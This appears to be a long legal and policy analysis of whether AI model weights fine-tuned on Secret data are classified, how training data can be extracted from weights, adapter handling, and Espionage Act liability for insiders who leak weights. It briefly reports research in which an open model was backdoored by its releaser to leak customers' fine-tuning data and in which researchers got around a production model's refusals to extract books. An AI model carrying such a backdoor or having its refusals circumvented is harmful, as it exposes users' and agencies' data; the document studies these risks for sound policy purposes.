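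Encryption suggests a way to choose between the two views. The government sends Secret messages over public lines after encrypting them with approved equipment. The encrypted signal doesn't need Secret handling in transit, even though it contains the whole message, because someone who intercepts it shouldn't be able to recover the message. Weights have no separate key, so anyone who has the file can run the model, question it and train it further. The most sensible reading of the order is therefore that fine-tuned weights are derivatively classified if a capable adversary could extract classified information from them. No court has adopted this reading, and an agency could defend a stricter one.

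Such an adversary might not need any of the training text. Suppose the Navy trains an image-recognition model on secret satellite photographs. The model can't reproduce the photographs, but if it reliably distinguishes two classes of submarine in blurred images, a foreign navy that tests it will learn how much detail American satellites can capture. If that capability is already classified, the weights reveal it, and a test that looked only for memorized photographs would miss the leak.

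### Unclassified data that adds up to a secret

A model could also become classified without any classified training data. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the items do not reveal separately. For example, a list of flights and a list of fuel deliveries might together show where a covert mission will start, even if each list is harmless alone.

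Military staff were already raising this problem in February 2024, when Navy Captain Xavier Lugo said that five people had asked about it that day, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. Lugo, who led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group on generative AI, gave the example of maintenance manuals and scraps of operational information, which someone could combine to work out where a unit would be and when. He also doubted that users could tell whether a secret that a model pieced together was real.

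An experiment shows that training alone can make such a connection. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on statements of the distance between known cities and an unnamed city, identified only by a code number. No single distance identifies the city. After training, a model could state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns. Still, if the code number had stood for a hidden base and the distances had come from unclassified travel records, the weights would have contained a relationship that no single record revealed.

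Officials would find the compilation rule hard to apply to a model like this. To classify a compilation, an official with original classification authority normally has to explain what the combination reveals, unless a classification guide already covers it. That is harder with a model than with a folder of documents, because somebody has to think of the right question to ask the model before the official can see what it reveals. If a stock model can make the same inference from records pasted into a prompt, the records themselves need protecting, whether or not the weights are classified. The rule is most useful for a model such as Defense Llama, where an agency or its contractor has trained on a chosen set of unclassified material about one military subject. It is much less useful for base weights, because compilations must also meet the order's condition on government ownership, production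 or control.

### How much training data comes back out

The most detailed recent measurements of memorization are for books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) split books into overlapping 100-token passages, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and used the model's probabilities to calculate how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. To do so at least half the time, a model has to give each correct token a probability of almost 99% on average, which rarely happens by chance. Llama 3.1 70B met that standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an older Llama model of similar size met it for 4.4%. Llama 3.1 70B met it for 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

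Average memorization rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular document is recoverable, and a low average would not show that the weights are safe to release. The most likely reason for the gap between the novels is repetition, because the web is full of quotations from Harry Potter. Intelligence files also contain repetition, since the same assessment can appear in a daily brief, a weekly summary and a dozen later reports that cite it. The most important secrets may be the ones that analysts repeat most.

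Safeguards in the finished product don't change what is in the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested models only through the companies' online services, with the filters on. They gave each model the opening of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking it to go on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book in nearly exact form after the researchers got around its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% without that step, while GPT-4.1 produced 4%. Someone who steals the weights can run them without the filters, so a classification decision ought to assume that there aren't any.

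A base model's memorization of books is only an analogy for a fine-tuned model's memorization of reports. Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning more directly in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. They fine-tuned models on text containing people's email addresses and checked at intervals which addresses they could extract. Some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on similar-looking ones, and these made up as many as a third of the memorized addresses in their experiments. Adding more addresses to the training data also made the model up to 7.5 times as likely to reveal others. A model can therefore pass an agency's leakage test and fail it later, after a routine update. A thief could also try training the model further to extract more of what it had memorized.

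The risk of leakage also depends on who released the base weights. Zhang, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that whoever releases an open model can first train it to reveal the data that later users fine-tune it on. They planted this behaviour in four models, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples as a customer would. Only by querying the finished models, they recovered up to 76% of the customer's queries exactly, and up to 95% under more favourable conditions. An agency that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't rely on leakage figures from models that weren't tampered with.

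One way to reduce the risk is to train only an adapter. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) found that models trained this way memorized considerably less than models whose weights were all updated. That is a good reason to use adapters, but a lower rate of leakage doesn't establish that a secret is absent, which is what an official needs to know.

The other method, differential privacy, comes with a mathematical guarantee. At each step of training, the computer limits how far any one record can move the weights and then adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results, the training procedure M satisfies

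P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits the record's influence, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that it trained this way from the start. It used an ε of at most 2 and defined a "record" as a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so adding or removing one such stretch could make any particular result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. When Google's researchers gave the model 50 tokens from its training data, they found no sign that it had memorized the next 50. However, Google judged VaultGemma only about as capable as non-private models from about five years earlier.

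This guarantee is the best evidence an agency could offer for leaving weights unclassified, but it protects individual records, and classification applies to information that may appear in many of them. A spy's name that appears in only one record is well protected, but if it appears in ten, the limit becomes e^20, or nearly 500 million, which offers no protection. Google warned that VaultGemma could provide facts that many training sequences mention. An agency could treat all the reports on one source as a single record, but it would first have to know every place where the secret appears.

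### Copyright courts and intelligence lawyers on the same question

Courts elsewhere have had to decide whether a model contains its training data, but in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced almost word for word in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. It considered this copying, even though the lyrics were stored as probabilities spread across the weights. The decision was open to appeal.

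A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. It had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any took place in Britain. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store the photographs and never had. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

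The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both courts asked whether the protected works were in the weights, and neither treated training on a work as enough by itself. The judges in Munich had lyrics that the model recited on request, while the judge in London had expert evidence that the weights did not store the images. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office similarly said that the status of weights depends on how much protected expression the model has memorized.

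Copyright is too lenient an analogy for secrecy law in one respect. A system that has learned every fact in a book without its wording may not infringe copyright, but classification protects the facts themselves. European data protection law is a closer comparison because it protects information about people regardless of wording. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The same test would be workable for weights trained on classified information, though few models fine-tuned on reports would pass it today.

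The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim rules on AI models for US intelligence agencies in November 2024. The rules deal mainly with information about Americans, which agencies may keep and search only under guidelines that the Attorney General approves. They don't cover classification levels, but they do distinguish between acquiring a model and changing it. By Feldman's account, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" its training data as long as the agency can't access that data in its original form. An agency that fine-tunes a model on information covered by the guidelines has to follow them, including the rules on searching, keeping and sharing. Feldman concludes that the modified model in effect has the same legal status as its training data. Even the prompts may count as searches of that data.

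Feldman thinks this works badly in practice. Pentagon rules generally let an agency keep unreviewed information about Americans for no more than five years, so one document due for deletion could force an agency to discard a whole model. A user might also need permission to see every document in the training set, even if the model never reveals any of them. Feldman would instead base the rules on what users see, with exemptions for models that have passed tests for memorization and have filters on their answers. The guidance allows another reading, because it requires agencies to apply the individual rules only "where applicable". Feldman considers that reading hard to defend and expects cautious agency lawyers to reject it.

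The proposal is reasonable for privacy but works poorly for secrecy. Of the protections Feldman lists, only those that shaped the weights during training, such as differential privacy, still apply to a stolen file, while filters and audit logs do not. Rules about users can sensibly be based on what users see, but officials can learn little from that about the damage a stolen file could do.

### Who decides, and with what guidance

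In practice, the engineers who train the model, or the security officer who advises them, first decide whether its weights are classified. They are derivative classifiers and are supposed to follow a security classification guide, in which an agency states which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. A missile programme's guide might list the missile's range as Secret and its paint colour as unclassified. The engineers need the guide to include an entry for weights trained on the programme's data.

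The Pentagon once promised guidance of this kind. Lugo told DefenseScoop that Task Force Lima had to finish several products, including a classification guide for language models, before it could declare its mission complete. He said the task force was also helping an interagency group write guidelines for the whole government. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and does not appear to have published a guide. One may exist in restricted form, since agencies often withhold their classification guides. If so, engineers on one programme might be following a rule that outsiders, including the developer of the base weights they use, have never seen.

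The Pentagon's main public document on securing AI systems, its July 2025 cybersecurity guide, does not address this question. DoD (2025) states that the guidance "does not delve into classification differences", except to remind teams that systems for the most closely held intelligence must follow existing policy. DoD does ask data scientists, data owners and classification authorities to discuss the risk of combining information. It also advises teams to document where their data came from, because this helps in "categorizing" the resulting system. Here, "categorizing" means choosing security controls according to the harm a breach would cause, not classifying the system. ISOO's March 2026 notice has no rule for weights either.

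Without a specific rule, contractors tend to assume that a model inherits the level of the most sensitive data in its training set. The legal basis for this convention is only as strong as the argument that the weights contain the data. But incentives favour it, because engineers can lose their clearances and careers for leaving a Secret file unmarked and will probably face no penalty for marking a harmless file Secret. Contractors can also cite the security instructions in their contracts, which usually require them to protect whatever they produce from classified material.

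The convention can make models harder to reuse. DoD recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue, where other teams can find them and fine-tune them for new missions. If a team has trained a model on reports from three secret programmes, anyone who uses it may need access to all three, and few people will have that. The sensible response is to train separate models, each on less data.

Classification marking may eventually become partly automatic. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage its classification processes (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The memo behind the programme blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Such a system could help mark documents by comparing each paragraph with a classification guide. It would have the same difficulty with weights as a human reviewer,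 because they contain no readable text to compare.

### An adapter before and after merging

The strongest practical step is to use an adapter and keep it in its own file. Take one block of base weights, W, with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. It holds 268,435,456 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a block B, of 16,384 by 16, and a block A, of 16 by 16,384. Together they hold

2 × 16 × 16,384 = 524,288 numbers

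or about 0.2% of the number in W. When the model runs, the computer in effect uses the original block plus the product of the two small ones:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose an agency trains adapter matrices A and B on Secret reports. As long as they are stored separately from the base model's weights W, W still matches the developer's copy, so the agency can mark A and B Secret and leave W unclassified.

The White House order supports this arrangement. It requires derivative classifiers to put classified information in a classified addendum, whenever practicable, if it is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The drafters had in mind a report with a secret annex, but the description also fits an adapter very well.

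After merging, nobody can mark 0.2% of the file Secret and the rest unclassified, because the Secret part is no longer in any particular place. The computer calculates W′ and saves it as one block. Each of its 268 million numbers is an original weight plus a sum of 16 products from B and A, so in general every number has changed. Merging doesn't hide the adapter, though. Anyone who has W can subtract it from W′ to get BA, then use standard algebra to split BA into two small blocks that do the same job as B and A, apart from rounding errors. The developer has W, and if the model is open, anyone can download it.

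| Item | Adapter in its own file | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Unclassified, and checkable against the developer's copy | Unclassified only if the agency kept a clean original |
| Adapter | Secret | Secret, and recoverable from the merged file |
| File that runs the model | Two files, which the computer combines in memory | One Secret file |
| Training reports, logs and saved intermediate versions | Secret | Secret |
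| Training program and general settings | Unclassified unless they reveal the mission | The same |

The small size of an adapter is no reason to leave it unclassified, since an informant's name takes up only a few bytes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If adapters had the same capacity, which nobody has shown, this adapter could hold about 236 kilobytes, or 40,000 words of plain text. Real adapters usually cover several blocks in every layer of the model and would have room for far more.

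Agencies that fine-tune all of a model's weights can still subtract the original weights to see what changed, but the difference will usually be as large as the model, so they have no small file to secure separately. Their only unclassified version is the copy they made before training.

### Can an agency lower the level later?

Engineers who have marked a set of weights Secret cannot downgrade it on their own. The order gives that power to the official who originally classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated it in writing. For derivative material, this means the officials responsible for the sources, so a model trained on reports from the Army, the CIA and the National Security Agency might need approval from all three. Derivative material also takes the longest classification period among its sources. If one of 5,000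 training reports is classified until 2050 and the rest expire sooner, the weights stay classified until 2050.

An agency can also argue that the marking was a mistake. If the weights never contained classified information, the agency only has to correct the label, not downgrade the weights. This argument would suit a model that learned a house style from reports after engineers had removed the secrets. The agency would need evidence from testing, but failed attempts to extract a secret don't prove that the weights contain none.

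Researchers have tried to remove information from finished models, a process called unlearning, but the results so far wouldn't satisfy a careful official. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined methods that try to erase chosen material while preserving a model's general ability. On average, the models retained 21% of the material they were supposed to forget. When the researchers reduced the precision of the weights to four bits per number, a routine way to save memory, the retained share rose to 83%. If an agency had released such a model believing the secrets were gone, an ordinary compression tool would have restored most of them.

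Reviewing files before they leave a classified network is a separate obstacle for fine-tuned weights. A reviewer can read a ten-page report or check unchanged base weights against the developer's checksum, but fine-tuned weights contain no text to read and have no trusted copy to compare them with.

The reliable way to get an unclassified model is to go back to one that was never trained on the classified data. If the adapter is in its own file, the agency can delete it, keep the base weights, and train a replacement on unclassified material. The agency can also train a separate adapter for each classification level or programme from the start, so that withdrawing one leaves the others in use. If the engineers merged the adapter into the base weights and kept no copy of the originals, the agency has to ask the developer for them again.

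## Does the Espionage Act reach an insider who leaks weights?

The Espionage Act very likely covers a host insider who leaks weights fine-tuned on Secret reports, but probably not one who leaks only a developer's commercial base weights. The Act's main provision protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. Classification is strong evidence that material fits this description, but the jury decides. No court appears to have applied the Act to a model's weights, so the answer for base weights has to come from cases about naval intelligence files, aircraft factories and satellite photographs.

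### What prosecutors have to prove

Section 793 of Title 18, set out in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, contains three offences that a host insider might commit. Subsection (d) is for people with lawful access, such as system administrators. Prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant lawfully had possession of, access to or control over the material;
2. the material related to the national defense;
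3. if the charge concerns "information" rather than a document or other listed object, the defendant had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation;
4. the defendant willfully passed it to someone not entitled to receive it, or tried to, or willfully kept it after an entitled official demanded it back.

Subsection (e) applies the same rules to people who possess the material without authorisation, except that nobody has to demand it back. An administrator who takes a drive home without permission can therefore commit the offence just by keeping it.

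Subsection (f) applies to people who, through gross negligence, let defence material leave its proper place or be stolen, and to people who know this has happened and don't promptly tell a superior. An administrator who left an unencrypted backup drive in a car might be liable, as might a colleague who noticed the drive was missing and didn't report it. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, found that negligence prosecutions are rare, though courts-martial have convicted at least two service members. The maximum sentence for any offence under section 793 is ten years in prison.

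Section 793 lists a "model" among the objects it covers, but Congress chose the word in 1917 with physical models in mind. A drive could count as an "instrument" or "appliance", while a file sent over a network is more naturally "information". According to Mulligan and Elsea, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant had reason to believe information could be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign country, but they don't have to prove this for documents and other physical material. Somebody who carries weights out on a drive might therefore be slightly easier to convict than somebody who uploads the same file, though a cautious prosecutor would prove this in both cases.

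The U.S. Code's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* (section 794) covers spying for other countries. It applies to anyone who delivers defence material to a foreign government, party or military force, or to somebody acting for one, and who intends or has reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death only if the crime exposed an American agent who died as a result, or directly concerned subjects such as nuclear weapons, war plans or a major weapons system.

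A foreign AI company may be acting for a foreign government, and prosecutors can prove this without a written admission. In *United States v. Heine* (Hand, 1945), the appeals court upheld a man's conviction for working as an unregistered German agent even though he reported only to the Volkswagen company. The jury could infer that the reports were for the German state, since a car maker had little use for American aircraft production figures.

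A good motive is unlikely to help an insider's defense. An insider might publish weights because they believe nobody should control such a powerful model alone, or because they object to how the military uses it. Mulligan and Elsea report that no defendant has won an acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful leak.

### How courts have read "national defense"

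The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). A civilian investigator at a naval intelligence office in California sold a Soviet agent the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens. The defendants argued that the Act protected only information about the places and things it names, such as ships, forts and codes. The Court disagreed and defined national defense as "a generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". It also held that a leak can violate the Act by helping a foreign nation, even if it does the United States no harm.

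Later courts kept this broad definition but narrowed it in other ways, mainly by requiring that the information be secret. Heine compiled his reports on the aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues, conversations with factory workers and a visit to the World's Fair. Hand reversed his espionage conviction because the armed services had never asked anybody to withhold this information. Hand pointed out that if the Act protected everything useful in war, sending an ally a railway map would be a crime.

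Judges now tell juries that defence information must be "closely held". The defendant in *United States v. Morison* (Russell, 1988) was a naval intelligence analyst who cut the classification markings off satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier and mailed the photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the photographs had to be unpublished and unavailable to the general public. It also held that the Act has no exception for leaks to the press.

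Material can be closely held even when similar facts are public. This was the issue in *United States v. Squillacote*, a 2000 appeal by a Pentagon lawyer who gave official documents to an undercover agent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained in *United States v. Rosen* (2006) that the government's own assessment of public information can be secret, because disclosing it shows a foreign power which rumours Washington believes. This reasoning applies poorly to weights. If a model's base weights are already on the internet, an identical copy from a Secret network reveals nothing new, unless it shows which version the agency uses.

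Disclosure must also be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. Morison argued that the government should have to prove actual damage, but the court rejected that argument. Potential damage or usefulness to an enemy would be one of the easier points to prove for a leaked frontier model.

The state of mind that the Act requires is less settled. The jury in Morison's case had to find a specific intent to do something the law forbids. Rosen and a colleague, lobbyists for a pro-Israel group, had passed on secrets that they heard from officials. For information passed by word of mouth, the judge in their case also required a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Other judges have required less. According to Mulligan and Elsea, a judge in the 2012 case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, required only that the defendant had reason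 to believe the disclosure could do harm. If the defendant was trained to handle secrets, a jury could largely infer this from the classification.

### The argument over base weights

Suppose an administrator copies a commercial model's base weights from a Secret network onto a clean drive and gives them to a stranger. The weights are probably unclassified, because they belong to the developer, not the government. Can they still be national defense information?

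Prosecutors would begin with how the military uses the model. If it helps analysts choose targets, it is part of the "related activities of national preparedness" in the ordinary sense of those words. Hand also considered, without adopting it, a reading under which the Act covers both things made only for war and ordinary goods, such as coal, food and clothing, that have already been gathered for the armed services. On that reading, weights that a developer has delivered to a military network would count as goods already gathered, like coal in a naval depot.

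They could also point to a specific military harm. Someone with the weights can hold them fixed and calculate which small changes to an input would most alter the output. A hostile army could use this to search in private for camouflage that makes a targeting model miss a tank. Even if the same model is on sale to the public, buyers don't get the weights needed for this calculation.

The defence would reply that the government doesn't closely hold the weights. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on which wording of the test a court uses. Under the instruction in Morison's case, the test was whether the material was public, and base weights are not. But *Rosen* describes the test as whether the information is "closely held by the government", and elsewhere as whether it is "a government secret". Courts had little reason to choose between these versions because the documents nearly always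 came from government files, whereas base weights are secret mainly because a company protects its business.

Prosecutors could answer that the agency closely holds its own copy. But the Act protects information, as Hand emphasised when he said it did not matter that Heine had rearranged what he found. The same information is also in the developer's data centres, where the company decides who may see it.

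A defence contractor also holds copies of its blueprints, but the government normally classifies the design and tells the contractor who may see it, so it is the government that keeps the design secret, even inside a private factory.

It is also unclear who is "not entitled to receive" unclassified weights. In Morison's case and in *Rosen*, the courts defined this phrase using the president's order on classification, which has no rule about who may receive unclassified files. Prosecutors would need to rely on something else, such as the agency's rules for its network or the terms of the developer's licence. That might be enough, because the judge in *Rosen* read the phrase as leaving the executive branch to determine who is entitled. But a licence protects the developer, and it would be odd if a private contract determined who commits espionage. Section 794 doesn't contain the phrase, so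 this problem doesn't arise if the recipient is a foreign government.

The best precedent for prosecutors is a ruling on sentencing rather than guilt. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, was convicted of economic espionage for China involving material on the F-15 fighter, the Chinook helicopter and other aircraft. In 2011 an appeals court approved sentencing him under the guideline for gathering national defense information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* notes that none of the material was classified or even held by the government. Chung's lawyer warned that prosecutors could use the same reasoning under section 793, and the court declined to rehear the case.

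The warning came from a lawyer who had good reason to make the ruling sound alarming, and judges decide sentencing questions on a lower standard of proof than juries apply to guilt. Chung's material also described military hardware bought mainly by the armed forces, whereas a general-purpose model is less closely tied to the military. Google engineer Linwei Ding's theft of the company's AI secrets may be a closer comparison. Toren (2026), in *AI Trade Secret Conviction Highlights Espionage Risks*, reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade secret theft, under a statute that Congress wrote for private secrets.

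In 2025, a San Diego jury convicted a sailor, Jinchao Wei, under section 794 for selling information about the USS *Essex* to a Chinese intelligence officer. Much of the information came from technical manuals that carried export-control warnings. The case suggests that prosecutors can rely on government restrictions other than classification, but the manuals described the Navy's own ship.

The defence has the stronger argument if the leaked weights are identical to those the developer uses commercially. Judges limited the Act to government secrets because its wording could otherwise cover almost anything useful in war, and a company's product is close to the kind of material Hand worried it would cover. The executive branch's classification rules also treat such material as private. The Act could still deter people because the U.S. Supreme Court left the question to the jury wherever reasonable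 people could differ. A defendant with a good legal argument may therefore have to make it at trial, to jurors who have heard that the file came from a Secret network and was used to help select targets.

The prosecution would have a stronger case if the developer had trained a special version for the military and never offered it to anyone else. The government would then have its own reason to keep the weights secret, even if nobody had classified them. A binding order restricting who could receive the weights would also help, because secrecy would no longer be only the company's choice.

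### Offences that do require classified information

Three other statutes require classified information, so they don't cover base weights unless an official has classified them.

Section 798 of Title 18 sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly and willfully disclosing classified information about codes, cryptographic equipment or communications intelligence. Communications intelligence covers both information from intercepted messages and information about how agencies intercept them. Most fine-tuned models would fall outside the section, but it would probably cover a model that the National Security Agency had trained on intercepted foreign messages, if those messages could be recovered from the model. Mulligan and Elsea read the section as requiring that the disclosure harm the United States or benefit a foreign government at its expense. However, the statute is badly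 worded, and that condition may apply only to people who "use" the information, not to those who disclose or publish it.

Section 1924 of Title 18 covers government employees, contractors and consultants who knowingly remove classified documents or materials and intend to keep them at an unauthorised location. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone else saw the material or that it could do harm. The statute's definition of classified information includes information that the government "possessed", so it could cover a private company's file. But an official must have determined, under a law or executive order, that the information needs protection. The section also fits physical removal better than a direct upload to a stranger, since someone who uploads a file may not intend to keep a copy anywhere.

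Section 783 of Title 50 forbids government officers and employees to give classified information to anyone they know or have reason to believe represents a foreign government. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and anyone convicted also loses the right to hold federal office. Because the section applies only to government officers and employees, it doesn't cover an engineer at a cloud company or at the contractor that runs Los Alamos, though section 794 could still apply.

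If an agency classifies base weights without the authority to do so, the mistake may not help a defendant much. In *Scarbeck v. United States* (1962), an appeals court refused to let a diplomat charged under section 783 contest whether the documents deserved their classification. Another court took the same view of section 798 in *United States v. Boyce* (1979). Neither case involved a private company's property, so a court could still distinguish them, but a leaker would be unwise to rely on the agency's classification being improper.

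Nuclear data again has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which punishes anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that the data will have that effect. If weights contain a retrievable weapon design, or if the logs on a Los Alamos drive contain design details, prosecutors could use this Act without arguing about who owns the weights.

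### Two insiders who took software

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In 2016, after a dispute at work, the agency reduced his administrator privileges on the network where his team stored its code. Prosecutors showed that he restored his access, copied backup files containing much of the team's work and deleted logs of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

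Schulte's first jury failed to reach a verdict on the main charges in 2020. A second jury convicted him in 2022 of gathering and passing on national defense information, along with computer crimes and obstruction. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for those crimes and for possessing child sexual abuse images. Much of the evidence about the theft came from traces on the CIA's computers, and prosecutors didn't need a witness who had seen him send the files.

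This case is a difficult precedent for anyone who argues that software can't be national defense information. The material included source code and technical notes, which were valuable partly for what they could do when run. But the CIA had created the tools and classified the project, so the jury never had to decide whether a private company's software could be the government's secret. A developer's base weights resemble the tools in how they work, but they belong to the developer rather than the government.

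Harold Martin, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took material home for about two decades. When the FBI searched his house, shed and car in 2016, it found paper files and as much as 50 terabytes of data, the size of 25 copies of a trillion-weight model. The material reportedly included hacking tools. Prosecutors never charged Martin with giving any of it to anyone. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of willfully retaining national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

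Prosecutors charged Martin with twenty counts, each about a single document, and left out most of what the agents had found. If a stolen drive held both base weights and Secret files, they could similarly base the charges on a few clearly classified reports or logs and leave the legal status of the weights out of the case. This is probably why a court may not rule on base weights for some time, even after a serious theft.

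### How a trial would handle the secrets

A public trial can expose the information that the prosecution is meant to protect. Defendants can threaten to reveal secrets unless the government drops the charges, a tactic known as graymail. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to let judges address this problem before trial.

Under that Act, the government can ask the judge to let it give the defence a summary of classified evidence, or an admission of the relevant facts, instead of the original. Defendants must give notice of any classified information they expect to reveal. The judge then decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether it is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government can propose a substitute, which the judge must accept if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the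 Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss some or all of the charges, or decide a disputed fact against the government.

Fine-tuned weights would be hard to handle under these procedures. A defence expert would want to run the model and try to extract secrets from it, because repeated failure would suggest that it contained none. A written summary can't replace that test, but the government might offer supervised access in a secure room or admit the results of its own tests. In Schulte's case the defence wanted full copies of CIA servers for its computer expert, but the court allowed the government to provide more limited access. A judge might find a similar compromise for weights, though the expert would need enough computing power to run the model.

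In a case about leaked base weights, the secrets would mostly be in the surrounding evidence. The Act's procedures don't apply to an unclassified file, so the judge would protect the developer's interests with an ordinary confidentiality order. But to show that the weights relate to national defense, prosecutors might have to reveal which missions the model supports and what happens when an adversary fools it. An agency could reasonably prefer losing the Espionage Act charge to disclosing that information.

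The government is limited in how far it can show evidence to the jury while hiding it from the public. In *U.S. v. Rosen* (Ellis, 2007), it proposed to keep a substantial amount of classified evidence against the lobbyists from the public. According to the Knight Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*, the court found that giving the public only substitutes would in effect close parts of the trial, which the 1980 Act did not authorise. The government dropped the case in 2009, after rulings that made it harder to prove intent and to handle the evidence at trial.

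### Three stolen items compared

The table covers a host insider at an agency or contractor and excludes nuclear data. In the middle column, the model was trained on Secret reports, and an adversary could extract those reports from it. In the last column, the weights are unclassified, but the drive also holds logs containing Secret prompts and answers.

| Offence, main elements and maximum | Base weights alone | Fine-tuned weights | Drive with base weights and Secret logs |
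|---|---|---|---|
| **793(d) and (e):** defence information; willful disclosure to someone not entitled, or willful retention (10 years) | Doubtful. The government may not closely hold the information, and no classification rule limits who may receive it | Very likely | Very likely for the logs, if the insider knew the drive held defence information |
| **793(f):** lawful custody of defence information; gross negligence or failure to report a loss (10 years) | Doubtful, for the same reason about secrecy | Likely, for a careless custodian or silent colleague | Likely, for a careless custodian or silent colleague |
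| **794:** defence information; foreign government recipient; intent or reason to believe (life, or death in limited cases) | Doubtful, but stronger than 793 because entitlement is irrelevant | Very likely, with a foreign government recipient | Likely for the logs, with the same recipient and state of mind |
| **798:** classified information about codes or communications intelligence (10 years) | No, unless officially classified | Only if the reports concern those subjects | Only if the logs concern those subjects |
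| **1924:** government employee, contractor or consultant; knowing removal of classified material, intending to keep it elsewhere (5 years) | No, unless officially classified | Yes, if the insider takes the file away to keep | Yes, if the insider knew about the classified contents |
| **50 U.S.C. 783:** government employee gives classified information to a foreign government's representative (10 years) | No, unless officially classified | Yes, for a government employee but not a contractor's | Yes for the logs, with the same limit |

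The main dispute over the drive is likely to be what the insider knew. Someone who wanted only the weights might not know that the software had saved Secret prompts in the same folder. Prosecutors would point to the label on the drive, the insider's security training and the logs that administrators routinely read. This evidence would usually be persuasive, but a technician who copied one folder from an unmarked machine would have a better defence than an administrator who had configured the logging.

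A separate adapter creates a similar problem. An insider who takes only the base weights falls in the first column, but also taking the adapter, which could be a single small file in the same directory, moves the insider to the second.

### A British law that covers both kinds of secret

The United Kingdom has removed much of this uncertainty for leaks that involve foreign states. Section 1 of its National Security Act 2023 covers "protected information", meaning information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the UK's safety or interests. It doesn't need a classification marking. Prosecutors must show that the defendant, in obtaining, keeping or disclosing the information, had a purpose that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

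Section 2 separately makes it an offence to obtain or disclose trade secrets without authority, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A trade secret must be commercially valuable because it isn't generally known, and it must be something its holder could reasonably be expected to protect. A developer's unpublished base weights fit that definition well. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the weights were a government secret or that the leaker had a purpose prejudicial to the UK.

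Both sections apply only if the defendant is acting for a foreign power, and knows it or has reason to know it, or intends to benefit one. They would cover a Ministry of Defence administrator who sold base weights to a foreign intelligence service, but might not cover one who published them out of a belief in open software. The Official Secrets Act 1989 could apply to the second administrator if the disclosure damaged defence, and it doesn't require a classification marking either, but its maximum sentence is only two years.

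## Which other criminal laws apply if the leaked weights are not classified?

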